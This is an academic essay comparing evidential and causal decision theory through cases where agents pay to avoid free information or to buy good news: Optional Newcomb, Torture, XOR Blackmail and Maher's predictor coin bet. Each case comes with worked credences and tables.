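An agent who follows CDT at both stages takes both boxes whether or not it looks. If q is its credence that box B is full, each plan is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so looking has zero value. An agent who follows CDT now but expects to be converted to EDT would pay to see the contents, because it holds q fixed and foresees that its converted self will forgo $1,000 unless it knows what is in box B. Looking has a negative value only for an agent who follows EDT at both stages. The earlier self has to treat its later choice as evidence of what is in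 the box, and the later self has to stop doing so once it has seen inside. In this respect Optional Newcomb differs from Isaacs and Levinstein's main case, Torture, where EDT recommends paying for better news although no later decision depends on it.

In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed writes that EDT evaluates future options in the same way as present ones. He counts this among the theory's unorthodox features but finds it defensible. On that view, paying not to look is no stranger than Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. But Ulysses expected the Sirens to corrupt his judgement, whereas the agent in Optional Newcomb expects its later self to have the same aims, follow the same theory and know more.

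EDT can also place a negative value on looking in a version of the coin bet, which wins $6 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Suppose that a predictor places the coin under a cup instead of tossing it, and that anyone who takes the bet may also claim a $1 bonus, whichever side is up. She placed the coin heads up if she predicted that the agent would take the bet without the bonus, and tails up otherwise. Her predictions are right 99% of the time. An agent who follows EDT and doesn't look will take the bet without the bonus, for an expected 0.99 × $6 − 0.01 × $10 = $5.84. If it looks first, it will take both the bet and the bonus on seeing heads, for $7, and decline the bet on seeing tails. In neither case does it take the bet without the bonus, so its credence in heads given that it looks is 0.01, and its expected payoff from looking is $0.07. The value of looking is therefore −$5.77, whereas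 an infallible witness was worth $3 in the original bet. An agent who follows CDT and knows that it would always claim the bonus if it bet also has a credence of 0.01 in heads. It would decline the bet without looking, so looking is worth $0.07 to it.

### Arntzenius's case against EDT

Arntzenius bases an argument on reversals of this kind. He proposes a principle, Weak Desire Reflection, which requires the value an agent now assigns to an act to equal the value it expects, on average, to assign later, if all that happens in between is that the agent conditionalizes on new evidence. To defend the principle, he imagines a friend who started with the same credences and utilities as you and has since learned something. She is allowed to tell you what to do but not what she has learned. He says that you should surely take her advice, and that your better-informed future self is in the same position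 as the friend.

His example is a small Newcomb problem. Mary can take a box that holds $10 or nothing, or take it together with a box that holds $1. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so under EDT the uncertain box alone is worth $9 and both boxes are worth $2. Mary types her choice into a computer, and before anyone acts on it she sees what is in the boxes. She does not quite trust her memory of what she typed. Whatever she sees, she now values having chosen both boxes $1 more than having chosen the uncertain box alone.

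Suppose that Mary began by thinking she was equally likely to type either choice, so her credence that the uncertain box was full was 0.5. She now values taking that box alone at $9 and taking both boxes at $2, but on average she will come to value them at $5 and $6. Under CDT the values are $5 and $6 from the start. Arntzenius traces the problem to the conditional credences in EDT's formula. An agent's unconditional credence in a state must equal the average of the credences it expects to have later, but this need not hold for its credence in the state *given an act*. Mary's credence that the box is full given that she takes it alone is 0.9 now and will be 0.5 on average.

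As *Preference Reflection* remarks, defenders of EDT need to explain what is wrong with principles like this. They could say that Mary's friend is a poor adviser here. Mary knows beforehand that the advice will be "take both", so hearing it tells her nothing about the box, while following it is evidence that the box is empty. They could also fall back on a conditional principle that *Desire Reflection* states alongside the one about averages: given that an act will later have value x, it has value x now. EDT satisfies this principle in Mary's case, because taking the uncertain box alone is worth $10 given that she is going to see $10 in it. This position is coherent, but it doesn't remove the payment and only denies that an agent has to act as its better-informed self would advise.

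### The baseball bets and the argument from riches

In another of Arntzenius's cases, Mary bets on games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, of which the Yankees win 90%. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Without further information, the Yankees bet has an expected value of $0.70 and the Red Sox bet −$0.70. But before each bet, a perfect predictor of both the games and Mary's choices tells her whether she will win or lose.

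If Mary hears that she will win, under EDT she should back the Red Sox, since winning $2 is better than winning $1. If she hears that she will lose, she should still back the Red Sox, since losing $1 is better than losing $2. So she always backs the Red Sox, and loses 70 cents a game on average. A follower of CDT ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees and gains 70 cents a game on average.

Arntzenius offers this case as an answer to "why ain'cha rich?", because here the followers of EDT end up poorer. The announcement also has negative value. If Mary can foresee how she will react to it, it is worth −$0.70 − $0.70 = −$1.40 to her, and she should pay up to $1.40 to keep the predictor silent.

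Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that later events cause earlier ones. They also object that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, reports that Ahmed developed this second objection in a later book. Ahmed argues that what counts is what the agent can foresee on its own evidence when it chooses. Those who back the Red Sox do better both among bettors who know that they will win and among bettors who know that they will lose. Schwarz replies that this amounts to judging a decision rule by its expected payoff conditional on the act, which is EDT's own standard.

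If the charge of incoherence is right, nobody could face the baseball bets as Arntzenius describes them, so the question of paying $1.40 to avoid the announcement would not arise. The charge would not affect Optional Newcomb, where the experimenters reveal what is in a box but not how the agent's own choice will turn out. The complaint about averages defends only the bet that Mary makes after the announcement. Before the announcement, her own evidence implies that hearing it will cost her $1.40 on average, so Ahmed's standard supports paying to avoid it.

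Much the same holds for a later exchange described in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024). In 2019 Ian Wells presented a two-round game in which a follower of EDT pays in the first round to restrict its own choice in the second, and predictably does worse than a follower of CDT. Ahmed answered that the comparison is unfair because the two agents have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson doubts that a defender of EDT can give this answer, because one-boxers and two-boxers in the ordinary Newcomb problem also have different expectations about what is in the boxes. In any case, Ahmed's answer concerns who ends up richer, and it doesn't change the fact that the follower of EDT pays to restrict its own choice.

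Weatherson's own game avoids the complaint. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "Up" or "Down". A demon hears this and guesses how the coin fell. The demon hasn't seen the coin but has accurately predicted the player's strategy.

| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

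If the coin lands heads, any theory recommends saying Up. If it lands tails, EDT recommends saying Down, because a player who says Down can expect 44, and one who says Up can expect only the average of 40 and 28. A player who follows EDT therefore reveals to the demon how the coin landed, and averages 42. If the player always says Up, the demon has to guess at random, and the player averages 127. Some versions of CDT, such as Dmitri Gallow's, recommend always saying Up.

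Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't consistently appeal to riches. The game is also another case in which EDT places a negative value on information. If the coin stayed hidden, a follower of EDT would say Up and expect 127, so they value seeing the coin at −85. A follower of Gallow's theory says Up either way and values seeing it at zero. As in Optional Newcomb, the follower of EDT would like to bind a later self who will know more, and hiding the coin does that.

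### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells defended EDT in a different way in the early 1980s, by denying that it recommends one-boxing. He held that the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice have a common cause, which can affect the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent can be aware of these before acting. The argument is called the tickle defence, after an imaginary tickle in the little finger that the agent feels if and only if the million is in the box. An agent who had noticed the tickle, or its absence, would learn nothing more about the box from their own choice.

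Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning. Let C be the common cause, A the act and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Given T, the common cause makes no further difference to what the agent does:

Cr(A | T & C) = Cr(A | T & not-C)

If the agent is certain of T, its act is therefore no evidence about C, and so no evidence about the state K that C produces:

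Cr(K | A & T) = Cr(K | T)

EDT's formula now gives the same results as CDT's. In the smoking problem, the agent already knows how much it wants to smoke, so lighting up gives it no new evidence about the lesion, and it may as well smoke. In Newcomb's problem, it takes both boxes.

This does remove the payment. An agent that knows its own motives when the experimenters ask for a dollar learns nothing about box B from its decision to pay or not to pay. It will take both boxes whether or not it looks, so looking has zero value and it keeps the dollar. But it also gives up the expected $990,000, so it can no longer object to CDT on the ground that CDT's followers end up poorer.

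The defence works only if self-knowledge removes almost all of the correlation between the agent's choice and the contents of box B. Suppose the agent has taken account of its motives, and its credence that box B is full is still higher by d if it takes only that box than if it takes both. EDT still favours one-boxing if d × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, that is, if d is above 0.001. In the original problem d is 0.98. If introspection reduced it to 0.2, the agent would still pay up to $199,000 not to look. The description of the predictor doesn't guarantee that introspection would reduce d any further. She might have simulated the agent's whole deliberation, including a change of mind that was not evident from its earlier feelings. Isaacs and Levinstein consider it unclear whether the defence works in Newcomb's problem.

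Simon Huttegger has tried to drop the assumption that the agent can directly observe its own beliefs and desires. In his model, as Khan describes it, the agent starts with some credence that it will take both boxes, shifts this towards whichever act looks better, treats the shift as evidence about what is in the box, and recalculates. In Newcomb's problem this process leads a follower of EDT to take both boxes, regardless of how the tickle operates. Khan shows that the result does not hold in Death in Damascus, where a traveller must choose between two cities and Death is waiting in whichever one he predicted the traveller would choose. There the outcome depends on details of the process that the theory does not specify.

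Jeffrey suggested that an agent should choose only a ratifiable act, meaning one that would still look best after the agent learned that it was about to perform it. One-boxing supposedly fails this test. Skyrms objects that to apply the test, the agent has to take in new information about itself and recalculate, and EDT may assign that a negative value. If recalculating would lead the agent to take both boxes, then by the figures above, recalculating is worth −$979,000, the same as looking in the box.

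The same difficulty threatens Eells's defence whenever an agent can choose whether to examine its motives. Eells could answer that people feel their desires whether they want to or not. Such an agent would not pay to keep box B closed. But suppose that, before the first tickle, someone offered it a pill that would dull all awareness of its motives without changing its one-boxing. Under EDT, it should pay up to $979,000 for the pill.

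## Evidential decision theory and paying for better news

In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". The proverbial ostrich buries its head to avoid seeing danger, but this doesn't keep the danger away. In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, Lewis (1988) called the fault "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent manages the news when it picks an act because the act would be a welcome sign about something it can't control. In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow says followers of CDT complain that EDT favours such acts even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. Gallow thinks that news about the good an act would do is a reason to perform it, but that news that the world is already good is not.

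Lewis had Newcomb's problem in mind, where one-boxing is good news about box B. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with his conclusion but think he chose the wrong case. Philosophers dispute the right choice in Newcomb's problem, and FDT recommends one-boxing for reasons unrelated to news. So does Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which tells agents to do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do at the beginning of their lives. An agent bound to one-box before the forecast would very probably find the box full. One-boxing alone therefore does not make an agent an ostrich. A better test would be a case where EDT gives plainly foolish advice and its rivals do not.

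### Torture

Isaacs and Levinstein call their test case Torture. Kidnappers have locked John in a cell and tossed a fair coin in private. If it landed heads, they will let him go unharmed, and if it landed tails, they will torture him. Before he learns his fate, he goes through two rounds, each with a flash of light. If the coin landed tails, the light is red with probability 0.9 and green with probability 0.1. If it landed heads, these probabilities are reversed.

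When John sees a green light, he has nothing to decide. When he sees a red one, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red. His captors then erase his memory. John is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

Under CDT and FDT, John should keep his dollar because paying cannot affect the coin. Under EDT, he has to compare how likely torture is given each choice.

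1. Suppose he doesn't pay. Then he never pays, so the light in front of him is honest and his credence in torture is 0.9.
2. Suppose he pays. Then he pays whenever he sees red, so the two lights must be either red and red, or green and red.
3. If both are red, he rigged the later one and only the earlier one is evidence. His credence in torture should then be 0.9. If the first was green, both lights are honest and they cancel out, so it should be 0.5.
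4. He can't tell which of these has happened, so if he pays, his credence in torture is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

Torture is therefore less likely given that he pays. He cares much more about torture than about a dollar, so under EDT he should pay.

One can resist this argument by denying that John's red light is evidence about the coin in the ordinary way. Some philosophers hold that self-locating information, meaning information about who or when one is, has no bearing on ordinary facts, a view Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis. On this view, the only thing John learns that bears on the coin is that he sees red at least once. The probability of that is 0.99 if the coin landed tails and 0.19 if it landed heads, so his credence in tails becomes 0.495/0.59, or about 0.84. Paying doesn't change this figure, because John can rig the device only after he has seen red.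 A follower of EDT who accepts the thesis will therefore keep the dollar.

Isaacs and Levinstein respond that most specialists reject the thesis and that it has an odd consequence. If the device flashed green, green, red wherever it now flashes green, and green, red, red wherever it now flashes red, the longer signals would be just as reliable. But John would be certain to see both colours at least once, so according to the thesis he would learn nothing about the coin from the flashes.

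### Bright and dim lights

They also change the case so that the thesis no longer matters. A second fair coin determines whether the light is bright in the first round and dim in the second, or the reverse. John then can never have the same experience twice, and all the major views about self-locating belief agree on his credences.

We can work out those credences by counting cases among 200 imagined prisoners in John's position, 100 with tails and 100 with heads.

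| | Red lights seen by the 100 with tails | Red lights seen by the 100 with heads | Credence in torture on seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 180 | 20 | 180/200 = 0.9 |
| Everybody pays | 189 | 29 | 189/218 ≈ 0.867 |

If everybody pays, 90 of the prisoners with tails see an honest red light and then a rigged one. Nine of the other ten see an honest red light in the second round, so the prisoners with tails see 189 red lights in total. Among the prisoners with heads, ten see red twice and nine see it once.

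Paying thus lowers John's credence in torture from 0.9 to about 0.867, the figure Isaacs and Levinstein obtain. The kidnappers still torture 100 of the 200 prisoners. The payments only produce more red lights, which makes each one slightly weaker evidence of torture.

If escaping torture is worth $1,000,000 to John, then under EDT this drop in credence is worth about $33,000 to him. He will probably have to pay in both rounds, so he should be willing to pay about $17,000 each time.

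John is paying for evidence about the past. The light is already either rigged or not, and he would be glad to learn that he had rigged it. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to a migraine sufferer whose biotech company warns of each attack a day ahead and, for an extra fee, will also send false warnings at random. Even EDT doesn't recommend paying the fee, since the attacks will be just as frequent. But someone who has just had a warning would be pleased to learn that they had already paid it. John can't remember what he did and is sure that he always does the same, so paying now gives him evidence that he paid before.

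If John knew that this was the first round, his credence in torture would be 0.9 whether he paid or not, and he would keep the dollar. The same is true if he habitually pays after dim red lights but not after bright ones, because only a payment after a bright light could have rigged the dim light he now sees.

Some philosophers count memory loss as irrational in itself. For them, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest a version in which John has a twin and both are sure they will choose alike. The tickle defence doesn't help either, because the news depends on what John chooses, whatever motives he notices beforehand.

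The coin bet can take the same form. Suppose the agent cannot withdraw from the bet, which wins $6 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The witness, who is right 80% of the time, reports twice, once aloud and once in a whisper, in random order. The agent forgets the first report before it hears the second. Whenever it hears "tails", it may pay 30 cents to make any later report "tails" as well.

If the agent doesn't pay, its credence in tails is 0.8 and the bet looks worth −$6.80. If it pays, its credence is about 0.76 and the bet looks worth −$6.14. The bet therefore looks 66 cents better if the agent pays, and an agent who has just heard "tails" expects to spend only 56 cents in all, so EDT recommends paying. Averaged over all participants, payers lose 35 cents on top of the $2 that the bet costs them anyway.

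### A sure loss from the same reasoning

Conitzer (2015) showed in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that a follower of EDT who reasons like John can even lose money for certain. In his example, Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

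On Sunday, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Then, each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin came up "opposite". The Sunday bet has an expected return of 21, so she buys it under either theory.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Her credence in "opposite" is now 2/3, so the new bet has an expected return of 22. It costs 24, so under CDT she turns it down. Under EDT, buying it is evidence that she also buys it in the black room, so she expects to gain 9 twice if the coin came up "opposite" and lose 24 once if it came up grey. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys the bet. By the same reasoning she buys it in the black room too, and she ends up 2 poorer however the coins fell.

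Conitzer traces Beauty's mistake to biased selection. In the white room, Beauty counts the black-room bets that win. She leaves out the black-room bet that loses, because it occurs only when a black room is followed by a grey one, and the white walls rule that out. John has a similar bias, since he judges the habit of paying only from moments when he sees red, and the habit makes those moments more common.

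### Whether the criterion covers a corrupted signal

Unlike the agent in Optional Newcomb, John does not need to guard against his own later choices. Nothing he does in the second round can help or harm him, apart from spending another dollar, so he is paying only for better news.

It is less clear that Torture is a case of paying to avoid free information before a choice, as the criterion requires. John corrupts a signal rather than refusing to look at one. That difference may not matter much, since paying to corrupt a signal is hardly wiser than paying not to see it. But there are two other reasons to think that the criterion doesn't apply. First, the second light can't improve any choice that John has left, and by Good's proof such information has zero value, not negative value. Second, John doesn't pay in order to know less later. If he did, he would also pay when he knew that it was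 the first round, and he wouldn't.

A small addition makes the criterion apply to this case. Suppose that whenever John sees a red light, a guard offers to tell him truthfully which round it is before he decides whether to pay. If he accepts, he will keep his dollar in the first round, because paying would not improve his credence. He will keep it again in the second round, knowing that he rigged nothing earlier. His credence in torture is therefore 0.9 conditional on accepting the offer and 0.867 conditional on declining and paying. If escaping torture is again worth $1,000,000, EDT values the guard's answer at about −$33,000, even though the answer is free and changes nothing about the coin or the device. A follower of CDT or FDT keeps the dollar with or without the answer and values the answer at zero.

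With this addition, however, John does have to consider what his later self would do. The answer makes things look worse only because he would then keep his dollar. If he could commit to paying regardless of what the guard said, hearing the answer would have zero value. So EDT can have the fault of paying for better news without placing a negative value on free information. The negative value appears once the agent foresees that the information would stop it from buying the news.

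### XOR Blackmail

A follower of EDT can also be willing to pay for good news even when its memory is intact. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an artificial agent that trades on the stock market and has a credence of 0.4% in a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the agent a message if and only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay $100 million on receiving the message, or there is a scandal and the agent will not pay. The message explains this arrangement and asks for the money.

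Yudkowsky and Soares use a domestic version of the case, as do Levinstein and Soares in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage, and the sender of the letter asks for $1,000. This version is called XOR Blackmail because "xor" is a logician's word for "exactly one of the two". In an online entry, *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because the case doesn't fit its usual meaning. The sender didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to.

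Suppose the letter has arrived. Given that the homeowner pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000. Given that she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, as it would for any demand below $1,000,000. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, since paying doesn't get rid of termites.

Neither version of the termite story gives a probability for the infestation. If it is 1%, the average losses are as follows.

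| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Being disposed to pay costs her $990 on average. The formulas in *Cheating Death in Damascus* imply a difference of $1,000, because they subtract the payment even when she has termites. But a homeowner who would pay never gets the letter in that case, so she doesn't pay. This slip doesn't affect the paper's conclusion that she should refuse. With the figures that Soares and Fallenstein use, the trading agent would pay $99.6 million on average because of a risk with an expected cost of only $600,000.

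The homeowner can work all this out before any letter comes. At that stage, being disposed to pay is no evidence about termites, so even under EDT she regards her future payment as a waste and should pay up to $990 for a filter that blocks the predictor's mail. The letter is true, free to open and arrives before she has to choose, so paying to block it counts against EDT under the criterion.

The letter is free information even though it comes with a demand, because the demand carries no threat. The homeowner could send the predictor $1,000 on any day of the year, and she wants to do so only because of what she learns from the letter. A homeowner who follows CDT or FDT would throw the letter away, so she has no use for the filter.

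As in Optional Newcomb, she expects her later self to do something she now thinks is a mistake. Here, though, the mistake is buying good news, as John does.

Some defenders of EDT aren't troubled by such disagreements between earlier and later selves. *Naturalized induction*, an online essay sympathetic to the theory, points out that EDT recommends immediate self-modification to an updateless theory, under which an agent sticks to the policy that looked best beforehand. A homeowner who had changed herself in this way would refuse to pay and could leave her mail unfiltered. But she has to make the change before she gets the letter, because once she has it, EDT recommends paying.

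### Ostriches and pills

Ahmed sums up EDT as the advice to do what you most want to learn that you will do. He accepts that it sometimes recommends options that "scramble their own signals of bad news" and finds this defensible. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, he also distinguishes several senses in which a theory might be ostrich-like, some that fit every standard theory and some that don't fit even EDT. A sense that fits every standard theory is easy to find, because under any of them, someone who would be miserable on hearing bad news and could do nothing about it should prefer not to hear it.

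Ahmed favours a narrower sense of "ostrich-like", in which the theory recommends that agents tamper directly with their own beliefs, for example by taking a pill that makes them think everything is fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because agents have to judge it by the credences they have beforehand, and on those credences, taking the pill is not evidence that anything is fantastic.

Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't want to argue about the definition. They say that EDT gives John bad advice because it manages the news. This seems a fair answer, since John's dollar is wasted under any definition. The pill example does show that followers of EDT don't prefer ignorance in general. They pay for ignorance or a corrupted signal only when their own acts are evidence about something they care about.

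A defender could also insist that John's lower credence is correct, and it is in the sense that 86.7% of the red lights that payers see go with torture. But if John considers the habit of paying before the first light, EDT recommends against it. At that point paying is no evidence about the coin, and the 200 prisoners who pay make 218 payments, an average of $1.09 each. He would then spend up to $1.09 to have the offer withdrawn.

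### Adding a test of ratifiability

Another reply is to add Jeffrey's requirement that agents choose only ratifiable acts. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that this would plausibly change the advice in Torture. If John learned that he was about to pay, he would already have the good news and would do better to keep the dollar. If he learned that he was about to keep it, he would have no reason to change his mind. But they are sceptical of the requirement, mainly because it sometimes forbids every available act. In Death in Damascus, for example, whichever city the traveller decides on, the other looks safer.

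Yudkowsky and Soares argue that ratifiability can't stop EDT from paying in XOR Blackmail. In their view, the homeowner pays even if she knows she will pay and understands her own motives perfectly. The letter links termites to the payment itself, so when she imagines refusing, she has to imagine termites as well.

Whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right depends on what the predictor can foresee. Suppose it foresees only the homeowner's decision, and there is a small chance that she will fail to carry it out. Once she has decided to pay, the letter proves that she has no termites, and failing to pay would save her $1,000. Only refusing would then be ratifiable. If the predictor also foresees any such failure, Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and the test doesn't rule out paying.

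They allow one exception. A homeowner who is completely certain that she will refuse to pay cannot calculate the value of paying, because EDT's formula uses credences given that she pays, and these are undefined when paying has zero probability. They don't think this exception helps EDT much. They cite James Joyce's argument that EDT can't be the correct theory if it works only for agents who are already convinced that they will do the right thing.

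Under EDT, an agent's expectations about itself can also make it choose badly, as another of their examples shows. An agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it take the option it otherwise wouldn't have, in which case it will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If the agent is almost certain that it will take the $1, taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had struck, so under EDT it takes the $1.

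## Causal decision theory and the act of looking as evidence

In each problem so far where an agent who follows EDT would pay to remain ignorant, an agent who follows CDT throughout values the information at zero or slightly more. This may not hold generally. CDT ignores what looking is evidence for when the agent decides whether to look, but an agent who has looked knows that it has, and it can use this fact in its next choice.

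Maher (1990) showed in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* that when looking is a symptomatic act, CDT may advise an agent not to make a free observation if the agent knows that it will use CDT for its later choice. CDT never gives this advice if the agent can control its later choice.

### The coin bet with a predictor

A version of the coin bet, which wins $6 on heads and loses $10 on tails, illustrates both halves of the result. The witness is still right 80% of the time, but now a predictor has put the coin under a cup, heads up if she predicted that the agent would listen to the witness and tails up if she predicted that it would refuse. The agent thinks it is equally likely to listen or refuse. Its credence in heads is 0.9 given that it listens and 0.1 given that it refuses, so its overall credence is 0.5, as it would be for a tossed coin.

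If the agent chooses to listen, knowing that it has done so gives it a credence of 0.9 in heads before the witness speaks. If she says "heads", its credence rises to 0.97. If she says "tails", it falls only to 0.69, which is still above the break-even point of 0.625. The agent will therefore take the bet whatever she says. If it refuses to listen, its credence in heads will be 0.1 and it will decline the bet.

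The agent can foresee all this. But listening doesn't affect the coin, so under CDT the agent must value listening using its present credence in heads, 0.5. Taking the bet whatever the witness says is then worth −$2, and refusing to listen is worth $0. Under CDT, the agent should therefore pay any amount less than $2 to avoid hearing her.

| Plan | Value under CDT | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|
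| Refuse to listen, decline the bet | $0 | $0 |
| Listen, bet whatever she says | −$2 | $4.40 |
| Listen, bet only if she says "heads" | $1.40 | $4.12 |

EDT uses the credence of 0.9 for both plans that involve listening, so it recommends listening, which has an expected value of 0.9 × $6 − 0.1 × $10 = $4.40. This reverses the theories' roles in Optional Newcomb, where EDT recommended paying not to look and CDT was indifferent.

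The last row of the table shows the value of controlling one's later choice. If an agent who follows CDT could bind itself to do as the witness says, it would listen and expect $1.40, which is what her report was worth when the coin was tossed. An agent who follows EDT would not want to be bound, because it already expects its later self to choose well.

### Why the earlier and later selves disagree

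Write a_e for the act that the later self will choose after observing e. The present self's value for looking is

L = Σ_K Cr(K) × Σ_e Cr(e | K & look) × u(a_e & K)

The present self weighs each state K by Cr(K). After looking and learning e, the later self chooses an act a_e using Cr(K | look & e). If looking is no evidence about K, the later self has the credences that the present self would want it to have after e, and Good's proof goes through. If looking is evidence about K, the later self updates on e from Cr(K | look) instead of Cr(K), so the proof may not go through.

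An agent that controls its later choices doesn't have to hand anything over. For each result e, it can choose now the act that is best by Cr(K | e), which ignores the fact that it looked. Good's proof applies to that plan, so looking has a value of at least zero. However, the agent must later carry out a plan it no longer agrees with. In the coin bet, it has to decline after hearing "tails" even though it is then 69% confident of heads.

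According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), more information can lower expected utility when actions alter the probabilities of states. Maher's agent has no effect on the states, but the guarantee that more information won't lower expected utility still fails.

In the case that Schwarz calls Rain, the agent can make an observation that has nothing to do with the money at stake. It will choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. The agent thinks both predictions equally likely, so by its present credences the white box is worth $1 and the black box $0.50. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box. If it looks, it will conclude that the predictor expected this and take the black box. Looking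 therefore has a value of −$0.50.

Schwarz says Rain violates his condition that the agent's choice mustn't causally affect the probabilities of the possible answers. But looking doesn't make rain more or less likely. The condition fails only if the "answer" includes the fact that the agent has looked. In Rain, EDT also recommends not looking, for the simpler reason that people who don't look usually find $2 and people who do usually find $1.

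In Schwarz's other case, a psychologist has put a dollar in the box the agent was inclined to take, and an agent who follows CDT does better to leave a 90% reliable note unread. CDT still recommends reading the note if the agent controls its later choice, because such an agent must compare whole plans. Each plan that leaves the note unread specifies a particular box, which is worth only $0.50 by the agent's present credences, while reading the note and following it is worth $0.90. The case therefore doesn't contradict the second half of Maher's result, that control rules out advice against looking, though the agent would have got more by following its inclination.

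Maher also found that CDT may recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem when a later choice depends on what the agent has done. The coin bet, multiplied by a thousand, shows how this can happen. Suppose that after choosing, but before opening box B, the agent may bet that the box is empty, winning $6,000 if it is and losing $10,000 if it isn't. At the start the agent considers itself equally likely to one-box or two-box, so its credence that the box is empty is 0.5. If it takes both boxes, it will become almost certain that box B is empty and accept the bet, which is worth −$2,000 by its present credences. If it takes only box B, it will decline. Two-boxing gains $1,000 from box A but loses an expected $2,000 on the bet, so CDT recommends one-boxing. If the agent could commit in advance to declining the bet, it would take both boxes.

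### Whether the refusal is a mistake

Agents who listen to the witness gain $4.40 on average, while agents who pay not to hear her lose whatever they pay. This comparison looks like the complaint that one-boxers make against two-boxers. A defender of CDT can give the usual reply that the agents who refuse were unlucky in the prediction and made the best choice available to them. Of every 100 agents who refuse, 90 have a coin lying tails up. If all 100 had listened, they would have taken the bet and lost an average of $8.40.

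That reply is as good here as in Newcomb's problem, but CDT's advice still depends, oddly, on what the agent already expects to do. If the agent's credence that it will listen is x, its credence in heads is 0.1 + 0.8x. Listening has a positive value when the credence in heads is above 0.625, which means x is above about 0.66. An agent who is 70% sure that it will listen values listening at $0.56, while one who is 20% sure values it at −$5.84, even though both know the same things about the coin, the predictor and the witness.

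The difference grows as the agent deliberates, because leaning towards refusing makes it more confident that the coin is tails up, which makes refusing look even better. Unlike in Death in Damascus, where each tentative decision undermines itself, each one here supports itself. An agent who starts undecided and follows CDT will therefore settle on refusing and not regret it.

### Ratificationism

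Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, asks whether a modified version of CDT would avoid advice against looking. The modification he studies, principled ratificationism, forbids every act that isn't ratifiable by CDT's standards. An act a passes if no alternative b has a higher value than a on the supposition that the agent will perform a, where the value of b is

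U(b | a) = Σ_K Cr(K | a) × u(b & K)

He proves that looking always passes, given some assumptions about how the agent learns and chooses. He runs Good's proof with Cr(K | look) in place of Cr(K). Once the agent supposes that it will look, its present and later selves start from the same odds, which removes the disagreement that Maher exploited. In the coin bet, listening is worth $4.40 on the supposition that the agent listens, and refusing is worth $0, so listening is permissible.

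Refusing also passes the test. If we suppose that the agent refuses, its credence in heads is 0.1, so refusing is worth $0 and listening is worth −$8.40. Principled ratificationism therefore permits either act. If the agent could avoid the witness only by paying $5, paying would pass too, because listening is still worse on the supposition that the agent pays. The theory permits paying but doesn't require it, so it is not defective by the criterion, but it conflicts with Bradley and Steele's premise. If we add a rule for choosing among ratifiable acts by their ordinary CDT values, the agent again refuses, since refusing is worth $0 and listening is worth −$2.

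Dziurosz-Serafinowicz argues that his theory can sometimes even *require* looking. He simplifies a case from Maher, in which a Professor Finkelstein has put one coin in a black box and another in a white box. A subject may bet that the black box's coin is heads up, and may look in the white box first. Finkelstein put the black box's coin heads up if he predicted that the subject would look. Winning the bet is worth 1 and losing it is worth −2. The subject's credence that the black box's coin is heads up is 0.5, or 0.6 given that the subject looks. Supposing that the subject doesn't look, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz calculates that looking has a value of 0.083 and not looking has a value of 0, so not looking fails the test.

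The calculation wrongly assumes that looking is evidence about the coin but not looking isn't. Credences with both features are incoherent unless the subject is certain not to look. In his example the subject is as likely to look as not, so a credence of 0.5 overall and 0.6 given looking implies 0.4 given not looking. With that figure, looking is worth −0.033 on the supposition of not looking, so not looking passes after all.

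His proof that looking is always ratifiable doesn't need the faulty assumption. He is also right that the theory can require looking. Suppose the predictor in the coin bet is right only 55% of the time. An agent who listens will then follow the witness's advice. On the supposition that the agent refuses, listening is worth 0.45 × 0.8 × $6 − 0.55 × 0.2 × $10 = $1.06, so refusing is impermissible. But ordinary CDT also recommends that an undecided agent listen in this case.

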